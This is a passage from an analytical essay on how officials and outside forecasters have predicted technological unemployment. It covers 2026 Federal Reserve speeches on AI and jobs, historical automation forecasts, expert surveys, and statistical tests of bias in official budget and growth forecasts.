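In his February 17 speech, Barr described three paths for the American economy. In the first, AI spreads somewhat faster than earlier technologies such as electricity, and productivity grows at least as fast as it did in the late 1990s. Unemployment may rise slightly while people learn new skills, but most keep their jobs or find others, and real wages go up.

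Barr called the second path a "jobless boom". AI agents take over many professional and service jobs, and robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport. Layoffs soar, unemployment becomes widespread, and people eventually give up looking for work because a large share of the population is "essentially unemployable". In the third path, progress stalls because developers run out of training data, electricity or money. Barr cited an estimate that the industry would need to issue $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If demand for AI then disappoints, the main danger is to the financial system, as it was after American railroads overbuilt in the late 19th century.

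Barr's first two paths differ partly in what new firms do. In his jobless boom, startups with radically different business models drive existing companies out of business but do not hire enough people to offset the lost jobs. Esposito and Zhang's estimates of hiring by new firms in the computer age are too imprecise to be strong evidence that new firms would hire enough.

Barr thought the research so far best fit the gradual path, though he did not rule out the others. The headline of Fortune's *AI doomsday where many workers are essentially unemployable is totally possible* (2026) gave a different impression. Much the same thing had happened with Haldane's figure of 15 million. When a speaker describes a frightening possibility for the sake of thoroughness, it may be the only part people remember.

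A week later, in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, another governor, Lisa Cook (2026), said that AI would create occupations that nobody can imagine yet, and noted that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. But she said displacement might come before job creation, raising unemployment and lowering labor force participation during the transition. She gave no dates or numbers for this, but the mechanism is clear and agrees with what Nora and Minc wrote about French industry in 1978.

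Cook also said that cutting interest rates may not reduce unemployment caused by AI. In an ordinary recession, people lose their jobs because customers are spending too little. The central bank cuts rates, spending recovers, and firms rehire. If AI causes the unemployment, spending may already be strong, and firms would not rehire the workers they let go, whatever the interest rate. A rate cut would then mostly raise prices. She thought education and workforce policy would be better suited to the problem.

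This is structural unemployment, and the test the American automation commission used for it in 1966 would also work for AI. If demand grows strongly and people who lost jobs in exposed occupations still don't find work, Cook's explanation will look right. If they soon find work, the problem was probably weak demand. The test takes a few years, and a central bank has to set interest rates in the meantime.

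### Warsh from July to November

Warsh was optimistic about AI on July 1, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner' in AI race* (2026). He was more guarded two weeks later when he addressed Congress. In *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress*, Warsh (2026) described the labor market as "broadly stable" and said the Fed did not know how much the economy would gain from building AI data centers. He noted that strong productivity growth had begun before AI could have contributed much.

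He was less guarded when House members questioned him. FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026) quotes him as saying that recent data showed no displacement and that AI seemed to have made workers "a bit more productive". He predicted more labor and more wages if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies. He then said that this shock was probably more significant than earlier ones, which is a reason to doubt that AI will follow that pattern.

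At Jackson Hole in August he mostly asked questions about whether and when AI would raise productivity across the economy, and whether companies would use it alongside workers or in place of them. He reported that annualized sales of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, exceeded $100 billion at the two leading laboratories, up more than 500 percent in a year. Token sales measure how much people use AI, but they don't distinguish companies that buy tokens to replace staff from those that buy them to help staff.

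By October Warsh was saying that AI would generate wealth but the path might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). On November 16, opening a Fed conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco, he described three scenarios the Fed's staff had begun to model. The table follows Stan's *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (2026) and Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

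| Scenario | Output growth | Unemployment | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment | Higher |
| AI displaces jobs | Above its long-run average | Above the full-employment level | Higher |
| AI disappoints investors | Slows, then recovers | A "more notable rise" | No lasting gain |

Warsh called the three scenarios "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, quotes Warsh's further caution that many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate". Warsh evidently does not expect any of the three to happen as described.

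Warsh's account closely resembles Barr's scenarios, but they differ on where the greatest danger to workers lies. Barr's worst case for jobs is that AI succeeds too quickly. If AI disappoints, he thought, the balance of risks would shift from the labor market to the financial sector. Warsh's phrase "more notable" suggests that unemployment would rise more in an investment bust than from displacement by AI.

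That is plausible over a year or two. The US unemployment rate rose to 8.5 percent in the 1975 recession, whereas the OBR's displacement scenario adds 1.4 percentage points to Britain's rate. But unemployment from a recession usually fades when the economy recovers, and unemployment from displacement might last much longer. If a recession adds three points for two years and displacement adds 1.4 points for ten, displacement causes more than twice as many person-years of unemployment.

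Unemployment rises in two of the three scenarios, so distinguishing between them requires looking at output as well. If output is growing quickly while unemployment rises, machines are probably replacing workers. If output is shrinking, the cause is more likely to be a bust. This matters because, by Cook's argument, lower interest rates would help in a bust but do little if machines are replacing workers.

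None of Warsh's three scenarios covers a technology that displaces workers without making the economy grow much faster, though the OBR's displacement scenario comes closer. They also treat displacement and a bust as alternatives, although the two could happen together. Employers could install AI during the boom, then use the recession that follows a fall in share prices to make the job cuts they had put off. The figures would look like an ordinary slump at first, and economists would learn the difference only when the jobs failed to return.

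Warsh gave no figures or dates for his scenarios, though the staff who ran the models presumably have some. That makes the scenarios harder to check than the OBR's, and because they range from a slump to a boom, events are unlikely to fall outside them.

The November speech was gloomier than his earlier ones. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, noticed that he spent more time on the downsides of AI than he had before. The labor figures he had cited in July and August do not explain this, since they were good. A likelier reason is the stock market, because the dangers of spending trillions of dollars on data centers had become more obvious in the preceding weeks. Nothing in his account suggests that the staff had found new evidence of displacement. (He has also argued that AI could hold down inflation, which gives his views on productivity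 some bearing on interest rates.)

The claims by officials differ a good deal in how far anyone could test them:

| Claim and year | Date | Size | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI taking jobs is 50 to 100 years away (2017) | 2067 or later | None | Many jobs lost to AI before 2067 |
| Self-driving vehicles will affect driving jobs (2017) | 2032 | Millions of jobs | Driving work largely unchanged in 2032 |
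| Technological unemployment is possible (2018) | None | Displacement at least as large as in past industrial revolutions | None at any given time |
| Jobs will adapt to AI (2024) | None | None | Lasting unemployment in exposed occupations despite strong demand |
| Displacement may precede job creation (2026) | None | None | New jobs that appear as fast as old ones go |

The only two claims that specify a year were made in 2017, before anyone had used a chatbot based on a large language model. Officials have since become more interested in the subject and less willing to give a year. That may be wise, since both 2017 claims now look wrong in some respect, but it leaves the public with few specific predictions to judge officials by.

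### What the American labor market shows

The unemployment rate shows no sign of technological unemployment so far. It was 4.3 percent when Cook spoke in February. It was also 4.3 percent in April, according to a central bank speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, which described that rate as in line with estimates of the natural rate. In August Warsh reported 4.1 percent, little changed for a couple of years. The four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was near its lowest level in decades.

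Employment looks weaker. Barr said that job creation had been near zero in 2025, but so had labor force growth. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs economists attributed weak job growth and steady unemployment to immigrants leaving the workforce, nearly 800,000 of them in 2026.

If a labor force of 170 million grows by 1 percent a year, employers have to add about 1.6 million jobs a year, or 136,000 a month, to keep unemployment at 4.1 percent. If the labor force does not grow, they don't have to add any. Unemployment can therefore hold steady in an economy that creates almost no jobs, so slow job growth alone is not a sign that AI is replacing people. Steady unemployment doesn't establish that AI is harmless either, because a shrinking supply of workers could be offsetting a fall in demand for them.

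The evidence is more worrying for people starting their careers. Cook said that demand for coders had declined and that unemployment among recent college graduates had risen over the last few years, while some employers were using AI for tasks they once gave to entry-level staff. She concluded that the transition had begun, even if it was too soon to see it in the overall figures. Warsh acknowledged in August that recent graduates were an area of concern, but he did not blame AI.

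Warsh's view of the wider labor market suggests another explanation for graduates' difficulty finding work. He attributes low turnover partly to the period after the pandemic, when huge numbers of workers changed jobs and found ones that suited them. If few people leave their jobs, employers have few openings to fill. This hardly affects people who already have jobs, but graduates looking for their first may search for months, and this could happen even without chatbots.

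The two explanations imply different patterns of hardship among graduates. If employers are simply hiring less, young people should have trouble finding work in most fields, including those where AI is of little use. If AI is the cause, the trouble should be mostly in exposed occupations such as coding, and experienced workers there should do better, at least at first, because AI takes over the simpler tasks.

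Cook's evidence about coders is consistent with an effect from AI, but offshoring was eliminating programming jobs long before chatbots, so the two causes are hard to separate. The same is true of the recent job losses in customer service. Esposito and Zhang found no link across firms between exposure to language models and job flows. The evidence that AI has affected young workers in a few occupations is therefore suggestive, and there is almost no evidence that it has affected total employment.

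An effect confined to recent graduates would barely change the national unemployment rate. If they made up 4 percent of the labor force and their unemployment rate rose from 5 to 8 percent, the overall rate would rise by 0.12 points. The overall rate fell by more than that between April and Warsh's speech in August.

Limited use of AI also limits the effect on employment that one should expect to find. Barr cited a Census Bureau survey in which 17 percent of businesses, and about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees, used AI in December 2025. In a McKinsey survey of mostly large firms, 88 percent used it, but most of these were still experimenting or running pilots. If firms with a fifth of the exposed jobs had adopted AI in earnest and cut one in twenty of those jobs, total employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by 1 percent, which is less than many occupations gain or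 lose in an ordinary year. The absence of a large effect by early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when most firms use AI seriously.

Warsh went further than this evidence allows when he told the House that AI had not displaced workers. Low unemployment could mean that few people have been displaced, or that those who were have found other work or left the labor force, and the national rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Claims for unemployment benefits are a good early warning of layoffs, but they come from people who have lost a job, so they miss companies that respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates. Nora and Minc had predicted this kind of displacement for French banks.

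A better measure would compare hiring rates for young people in more and less exposed occupations, over a period that begins before chatbots. Warsh told Congress in July 2026 that the Fed was thinking about the economy 12 and 18 months ahead, or July 2027 and January 2028, when AI might be adding to the workforce or temporarily disrupting it. He was describing what the Fed would watch and did not say which outcome he expected.

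## Forecasts from outside government

Academics, activists and company founders can predict mass unemployment without moving financial markets, and some have made much more extreme predictions than any central banker. They saw the same machines as officials did, so their forecasts help show how much of the official error was avoidable.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, and they were probably the academics whose failed prediction Wessel recalled. They argued that machines would produce more and more with less and less labor, and that people without jobs would buy little, so firms would sell less and lay off more workers.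 The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

"The Triple Revolution" said that no "responsible observer" would try to describe the exact pace of change, but it predicted that radical measures would become unavoidable "in the very near future". Some of its claims were specific enough to check.

| Expectation in 1964 | Outcome |
|---|---|
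| Productivity growth, above 3.5 percent a year since 1960, would speed up | It slowed, to about 1.5 percent a year after 1973 |
| Private employers would create few jobs, if automation worked well in services | They added more than 9 million between 1964 and 1969 |
| Black unemployment would not fall substantially | The nonwhite rate fell from 9.6 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969 |

The committee's calculations were more accurate than its predictions. It calculated that output had to grow by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40 billion to $60 billion to bring unemployment down to an acceptable level. After inflation, output grew by roughly $90 billion over the next two years, $30 billion more than was needed to keep unemployment steady, and unemployment fell from 5.2 to 3.8 percent. The 1966 Commission reasoned similarly. The two groups differed mainly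 over whether the government could raise demand enough, which it was able to do in the 1960s.

The Vietnam War complicates this test, as it does the Commission's. The signers had argued that military and space spending, then a tenth of national output, was already holding unemployment down, and they expected cuts. But firms still had to hire people to fill the extra military orders.

The committee was more perceptive about people who had given up looking for work. It estimated that more than 8 million Americans wanted jobs, twice the official count of the unemployed, and it expected more of them to leave the labor force for good. But overall participation rose over the next few years as women took jobs. The prediction fits Wessel's 2015 figure for men without work rather better, though anyone reading the memorandum in 1964 would have expected it to come true much sooner.

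### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, announced in 1957 with his colleague Allen Newell that machines could already think, learn and create. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines that Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), they expected extreme changes within about ten years.

Simon also predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates this to a 1965 book, which would make the deadline 1985. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), which would make it 1980. No machine had come close to this ability by either date.

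Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment. In a 1960 essay about work in 1985, he predicted that people would keep the work that needed flexible problem-solving, eyes and hands that could adapt to new tasks, and legs that could cross rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well.

His reasoning relied on comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker or machine gives up by doing one task instead of another. For example, a machine might process 100 invoices or settle 10 complaints in an hour, while a person might process 5 invoices or settle 2 complaints. The machine is faster at both, but it gives up 10 invoices for each complaint it settles, while the person gives up only 2.5, so the office gets more done if the person handles complaints.

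This works only while machine time is scarce. If the office can buy another hour cheaply, it has no reason to pay someone an hour's wage to settle two complaints that the machine could settle in 12 minutes. Comparative advantage therefore gives people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. Langlois thought it would still make economic sense to build machines that were brilliant at narrow tasks and useless at others, but general-purpose AI challenges that view.

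Simon overestimated how prosperous the economy would become. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts his forecast that the average family would earn $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. That is about $150,000 in 2000 prices, but average family income in 2000 was about $66,000. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, scoffed at the forecast because he could not imagine that families would find uses for so much money.

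### Leontief, Duchin and the office computer

In September 1982 another Nobel prize-winning economist, Wassily Leontief, revived the committee's 1964 argument. He wrote in *Scientific American* that computers and mechanization were displacing workers, and that the workers' lost purchasing power could then harm the whole economy. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) describes the essay as important at the time because of Leontief's standing.

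Leontief's detailed study with Faye Duchin, published in 1986, was less alarming. Leontief and Duchin used an input-output model, like the one BLS uses to trace what industries buy from one another, to estimate the effects of computers up to 2000. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by then, but made this conditional on how the economy performed. Unemployment was 4 percent in 2000.

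Leontief and Duchin were more pessimistic about office work. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt 1986), written for a federal commission, compared Leontief and Duchin's study with the BLS projections. BLS expected clerical jobs to grow by 26.5 percent between 1982 and 1995, slightly less than the 28.1 percent it projected for all jobs. Leontief and Duchin expected office automation to have a much greater effect. They assumed that word processors alone would raise the productivity of typists and secretaries by 500 percent, so that one person could do the work of six. Hunt and Hunt traced this figure to a short, unsigned trade journal article that was five times as optimistic as the other articles Leontief and Duchin cited.

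The model also had a structural problem. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, pointed out that it left out the extra demand that lower prices might bring. Suppose new machines multiply output per worker by A, prices fall in the same proportion, and customers respond by buying A^ε times as much. The number ε measures how strongly they respond. Employment is output divided by output per worker, so it changes by a factor of

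A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

If output per worker doubles, employment halves when ε is 0, stays the same when ε is 1, and rises by 41 percent when ε is 1.5. A model without this response treats ε as 0, the only one of the three values that gives job losses. As an example of why the response might be large in offices, Hunt and Hunt noted that people redrafted documents more often once they had word processors.

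Hunt and Hunt found no persuasive evidence that clerical jobs would decline significantly. They expected average or slightly below-average growth, and for about a decade they and BLS were right. They also wrote that the number of secretaries, more than 4 million in 1980, would "definitely increase", but secretarial jobs were later lost.

David Roessner of the Georgia Institute of Technology also got the timing wrong, but in the other direction. He expected voice input and AI to cut clerical employment in banking and insurance dramatically during the 1990s. Hunt and Hunt replied that nobody should base policy on a technology that had been "kicking around research labs since the 1950s". Their advice was good for the 1990s, but Roessner was right about which technologies to worry about.

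### What forecasters expect from AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Karger works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, so the project is not entirely outside government.

The survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent.

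The economists nevertheless expected an economy much like today's. Their median forecast was output growth of 2.5 percent a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically forecast 1.7 percent over the long run. They expected labor force participation to fall to about 58 percent by 2050, according to a summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). CBO projects about 62 percent. The gap is more than 11 million people, based on the institute's figure of 2.76 million per percentage point, though the economists did not attribute all of it to AI.

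In the rapid scenario, the economists expected growth of 3.5 percent and labor force participation of 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall in participation from today's level, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected unemployment of only 6 percent. They were very uncertain about this scenario, and their 80 percent range for participation was 45.5 to 61 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a separate panel's forecasts for a more demanding milestone. The milestone is AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming the milestone comes this century.

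The assumption makes the date earlier. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of reaching the milestone before 2100, so the chance of reaching it by 2050 is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 percent, and it passes 50 percent only in the late 2050s. The word "every" makes the date later. One stubborn occupation would delay the milestone even if AI had long since taken over most office work, so 2050 is not a forecast of when clerks or programmers will lose their jobs.

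The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best AI model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which meant that more than four fifths of the expected rise had already happened. Other forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

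### AI company leaders on jobs

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. His prediction is the most specific by an industry leader and can be checked in 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became far richer, but Karger and colleagues quote no date or number for this. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) also quotes Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, as saying that people would not be needed for "most things".

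Only Amodei's prediction has a date close enough to check soon. American unemployment was 4.1 percent in August 2026. For it to reach even 10 percent by 2030, about 10 million more people in a labor force of 170 million would have to be unemployed. If unemployment had been rising steadily toward 10 percent since Amodei spoke, it would have been above 5 percent by August. It need not rise steadily, though, and The Economist expects any disruption to show up in a recession, when firms have to make radical changes to survive. CBO expects unemployment of 4.2 percent in 2032, so if Amodei is right, CBO will probably have made one of its largest errors.

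The best early evidence for Amodei's forecast is a fall in employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose research Karger and colleagues review, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to firms' adoption of AI, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Even if AI caused the decline, a fall confined to young workers would barely change the national unemployment rate.

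AI developers have their own reasons to make such predictions. A chief executive who says that AI will replace millions of workers is also telling investors how large the market is. But the same claim can frighten voters and invite regulation. According to The Economist, Altman noticed that talk of disruption was provoking a backlash and now describes AI as "tools to augment and elevate people". If public opinion affects what executives say about jobs, their reassurances deserve as much suspicion as their warnings. These motives don't make the predictions false, and people who build AI see new models before anyone else.

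### Comparing the errors

The best-known outsiders predicted too much job loss too soon, and officials usually projected too little change in the mix of jobs. The first error concerns the number of jobs and the second concerns their mix, so the truth need not lie halfway between the two forecasts. In the same decade, an outsider can wrongly predict 15 percent unemployment while BLS misses most of the decline in typists. Officials could also be too optimistic about total employment, as when they assumed 3 percent unemployment in 1975.

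The comparison is unfair to outsiders because people remember the spectacular failures. Suppose outsiders publish 100 forecasts, ten bold and wrong and 90 moderate and right. If later writers quote all ten bold forecasts but only nine of the moderate ones, ten of the 19 remembered forecasts will be wrong. Websites still quote Simon's line about machines doing any work a man can do, while Langlois calls the more accurate 1960 essay "somewhat neglected". Few people now cite the Hunts either.

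MIT's *2020 Final Report* (2020), by a university task force on work and technology, was another quiet success. It found that automation had not overturned the labor market, and that companies had pushed back their deadlines as they tried to make new machines work for real customers. BLS is less likely to be judged only by the hits or misses people remember, because it publishes hundreds of projections at once and later evaluates most rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys give outside forecasters some of the same protection by recording each participant's forecasts in advance.

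Outsiders have had a clearer advantage in judging what AI would be able to do. In 2017, Mnuchin said AI's effect on jobs was 50 to 100 years away, and CBO first included AI explicitly in its main forecast in 2026, after Amodei and Altman had made their predictions. BLS still assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The surveyed economists saw a 61 percent chance that by 2030 AI would at least be able to complete nearly all five-day freelance software jobs.

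A correct forecast of what a machine can do, like an exposure estimate, doesn't show how fast employers will adopt it or how customers will use the savings. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, argued that automating some tasks raises the value of the tasks that only people can do. Agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. An accurate forecast of the tractor and the combine harvester would have explained much of that decline, but not what work people would do instead.

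Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of AI's long-run economic effects differed mainly because they disagreed about how the economy would respond to very capable AI, and much less because they expected different rates of technical progress. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but one expects labor force participation of 61 percent in that case and the other expects 50 percent. Their overall forecasts would differ by about 1.5 points. If they instead agreed that rapid progress would lower participation by 5 points, but one gave it a 14 percent chance and the other 28 percent, their forecasts would differ by only 0.7 points. Better information about the next AI model would do little to settle a disagreement about how the economy would respond.

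## Statistical tests for bias in official forecasts

Repeated forecast errors in one direction, such as officials' underestimates of change in the mix of jobs, can result from chance rather than bias. Economists have a standard test to distinguish the two and have often applied it to official forecasts of growth, budgets and inflation. There are too few cases of technological disruption to use the test, so the evidence on bias comes mostly from forecasts on other subjects.

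### The basic test

The test takes the error in each forecast (forecast minus outcome) and fits the equation

error = α + noise

The estimate of α is simply the average error. To see whether it is further from zero than chance would explain, one calculates

t = average error / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of forecasts.

Suppose a finance ministry forecasts growth five times, with errors of +1.5, −0.5, +1.0, +0.8 and −0.3 percentage points. The average error is +0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so the standard error (s/√n) is 0.39 and the t-statistic is 1.3. With only five forecasts, t has to exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. An unbiased forecaster would reach that threshold less than one time in 20. Overestimating growth by half a point a year would damage a budget, but five forecasts are too few to distinguish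 this average overestimate from chance. With the same average and spread, 14 forecasts would be just enough to reach significance.

Only three of the large technological shocks since the 1950s have run their course. Suppose officials had understated displacement in all three. If each error was equally likely to go either way, all three would still fall on the same side one time in four. A fourth error in the same direction, on AI, would reduce that to one in eight. The probability would fall below one in 20 only after six such errors. Counting hundreds of occupations separately doesn't solve the problem, because one unexpected technology causes errors in many of them at once.

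### Optimism in government budgets

The broadest study, Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), found that official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, were too optimistic on average.

| Average error | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, percentage points | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.8 |
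| Budget balance, percent of output | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.5 |

The two rows are connected, since when growth fell a point short of the forecast, the budget balance typically came in about half a point worse. A government that forecasts fast growth can therefore show a shrinking deficit without raising taxes or cutting spending. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of output, roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, so in effect both governments kept predicting that their deficits would disappear.

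Frankel suggests that optimism grows with the horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. If so, forecasts about technology should be especially vulnerable, since they have the longest horizons. But much of his European data covers only 2001 to 2009, ending in a global recession that hardly anyone had forecast three years earlier. His main estimates allow for repeated errors within a country, but not for one recession hitting every country at once, so the 33 countries provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

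He also found that officials overestimated growth more in booms. For each percentage point by which output exceeded its long-run trend, they overestimated growth three years ahead by a further 0.7 points. Some of this may be hindsight, because a trend line drawn through later years makes the peak before a slump look like an obvious boom, even if it wasn't obvious at the time.

The best reason to suspect that the optimism was motivated is the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits deficits to 3 percent of output. Frankel concludes that the pact made forecasts more optimistic, particularly in booms. His comparison within western Europe supports the first part of that conclusion. Three years ahead, forecasts made under the pact overestimated growth by 0.7 points more than those made outside it. The evidence on booms is weaker, because his regression estimates how forecasts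 responded to booms in countries under the pact but not separately in other countries. The response at three years was about 0.5 points, no larger than the 0.7 for all countries together.

According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries with deficits above the 3 percent limit forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would get back below it. Unbiased forecasts would be unlikely to fall below the legal limit so consistently. But a budget forecast also states what a government intends to do, and these governments had promised to obey the rule.

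Incentives can also encourage pessimism. Frankel reviews earlier research which found that Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to avoid missing its new balanced-budget target. Knowing that a forecaster has a motive to bias its forecasts is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the error.

### Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters

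Central bank staff don't have to make a budget add up. In *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, Romer and Romer (1996) compared the Fed staff's inflation forecasts, which began in 1965 and ran to 1991, with three commercial sources. One of these, Blue Chip, surveyed about 50 banks, corporations and consulting firms. The Romers were not testing for bias. They wanted to know whether a commercial forecaster would have gained by seeing the Fed's numbers, so they estimated

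outcome − commercial forecast = a + b × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast)

Suppose the commercial forecast is 3 percent inflation, the Fed's is 4 percent, and a is zero. If b is 0, inflation will average 3 percent in such cases and the Fed's forecast adds nothing. If b is 1, inflation will average 4 percent, and it is best to ignore the commercial forecast. Beyond the current quarter, the estimates of b were mostly between 1 and 1.5. The Romers found a similar advantage for output. The published version of the study, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), reaches the same conclusion about inflation.

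This is strong evidence that the staff were good at forecasting inflation a year or so ahead, but it is a poor guide to how well they could forecast the effects of a technology that takes a decade to spread. The same staff were slow to recognize the productivity boom of the 1990s.

Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, cite a 2008 study by the Romers, which found that Federal Reserve policymakers' attempts to add information to the staff forecasts were counterproductive. Binder and Wetzel find that policymakers did improve on the staff forecasts in later years, and that they added most when conditions were bad or uncertain. This offers some encouragement to officials who want to depart from a model when they think a new technology is changing the economy.

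Fed staff also forecast the federal budget, though they don't help write it. *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC* finds limited evidence of bias in those forecasts and finds that they contain useful information that CBO's do not. This comparison makes incentives a more likely explanation for Frankel's results for governments, though one central bank is a small comparison group.

### Political influence at the IMF

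*The political economy of IMF forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) examines the International Monetary Fund's autumn forecasts for the following year, covering 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. The growth forecasts were too low by an average of 0.36 percentage points for countries outside the high-income OECD group, but showed no significant bias for countries within it.

An average error can hide favoritism, because forecasts that are too high for friends and too low for everyone else may cancel out. Dreher and colleagues tested whether the errors were related to how often a country voted with the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, in the UN General Assembly. France agreed with the United States on 52 percent of votes in 2003, and Venezuela on 14 percent in 2004. In the more cautious of their estimates, a gap that size is associated with a growth forecast almost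 0.9 points more optimistic relative to the outcome. That estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and their other method gave the opposite sign when they left out the riskiest countries.

The results for inflation are firmer. As elections approached, the IMF forecast lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States and higher inflation for those that voted against it. For 2002, it forecast 5 percent inflation in Kenya, which rarely voted with the United States, and actual inflation was 2 percent. In the model, Kenya's voting record and the coming election account for 2.7 of those 3 percentage points.

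None of this establishes intent, as the three researchers acknowledge. IMF economists start from a statistical model and then adjust its results by judgment, and the reasons for their adjustments are not in the data. For example, the IMF underestimated inflation more in countries with fixed exchange rates. Its staff may have wanted to avoid setting off a currency crisis, or may have had too much faith in fixed exchange rates.

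### Have independent forecasters reduced bias?

If governments shade their forecasts to make budgets look better, an obvious remedy is to have someone else make the forecasts. Jonung and Larch (2004) proposed this in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* after comparing forecasts from four governments with those from three independent agencies. The table shows the average error in one-year-ahead forecasts of output growth, for periods that begin in 1987 or later and end in 2003 or 2004.

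| Country | Forecaster | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Government | +0.76 |
| Germany | Government | +0.61 |
| France | Government | +0.42 |
| Britain | Treasury | −0.04 |
| Belgium | Independent agency | +0.30 |
| Austria | Independent agency | −0.10 |
| Netherlands | Independent agency | −0.18 |

Jonung and Larch report significant bias at the 10 percent level for Italy, Germany and France, and for none of the other countries. Their published figures only partly support this. A simple t-test on the average and root mean square errors gives 2.7 for Italy, but only 1.4 for Germany and 1.2 for France, and with 18 forecasts per government, t has to exceed about 1.7. Belgium's average error is not much smaller than France's, and bias is hard to detect in such a short record. They found clearer bias in forecasts of potential output growth, but potential growth changes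 slowly, so one mistaken view of it can produce many similar errors in a row.

Martin (2013), in comments on *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, asked why the study covered only four governments when an earlier study had covered 15. He accepted that official growth forecasts were too optimistic but thought that, except for Germany, the evidence that the European Commission forecast better than governments was overstated.

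Another weakness of comparing countries is that a government that gives up control of its forecasts may never have been much inclined to distort them. The British Treasury's growth forecasts were accurate on average without an independent agency, so independence is evidently not the only way to avoid bias.

A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing, and Chile comes closest to providing one. Since 2000, independent expert panels there have estimated the long-run trends used to calculate the structural deficit, the part that would remain in normal economic conditions. Frankel credits these panels with keeping official forecasts from being overoptimistic, even in booms. Chile's one-year-ahead forecasts underestimated growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But his budget figures for Chile start in 1977, so the country's good budget average partly reflects forecasts made long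 before the panels existed.

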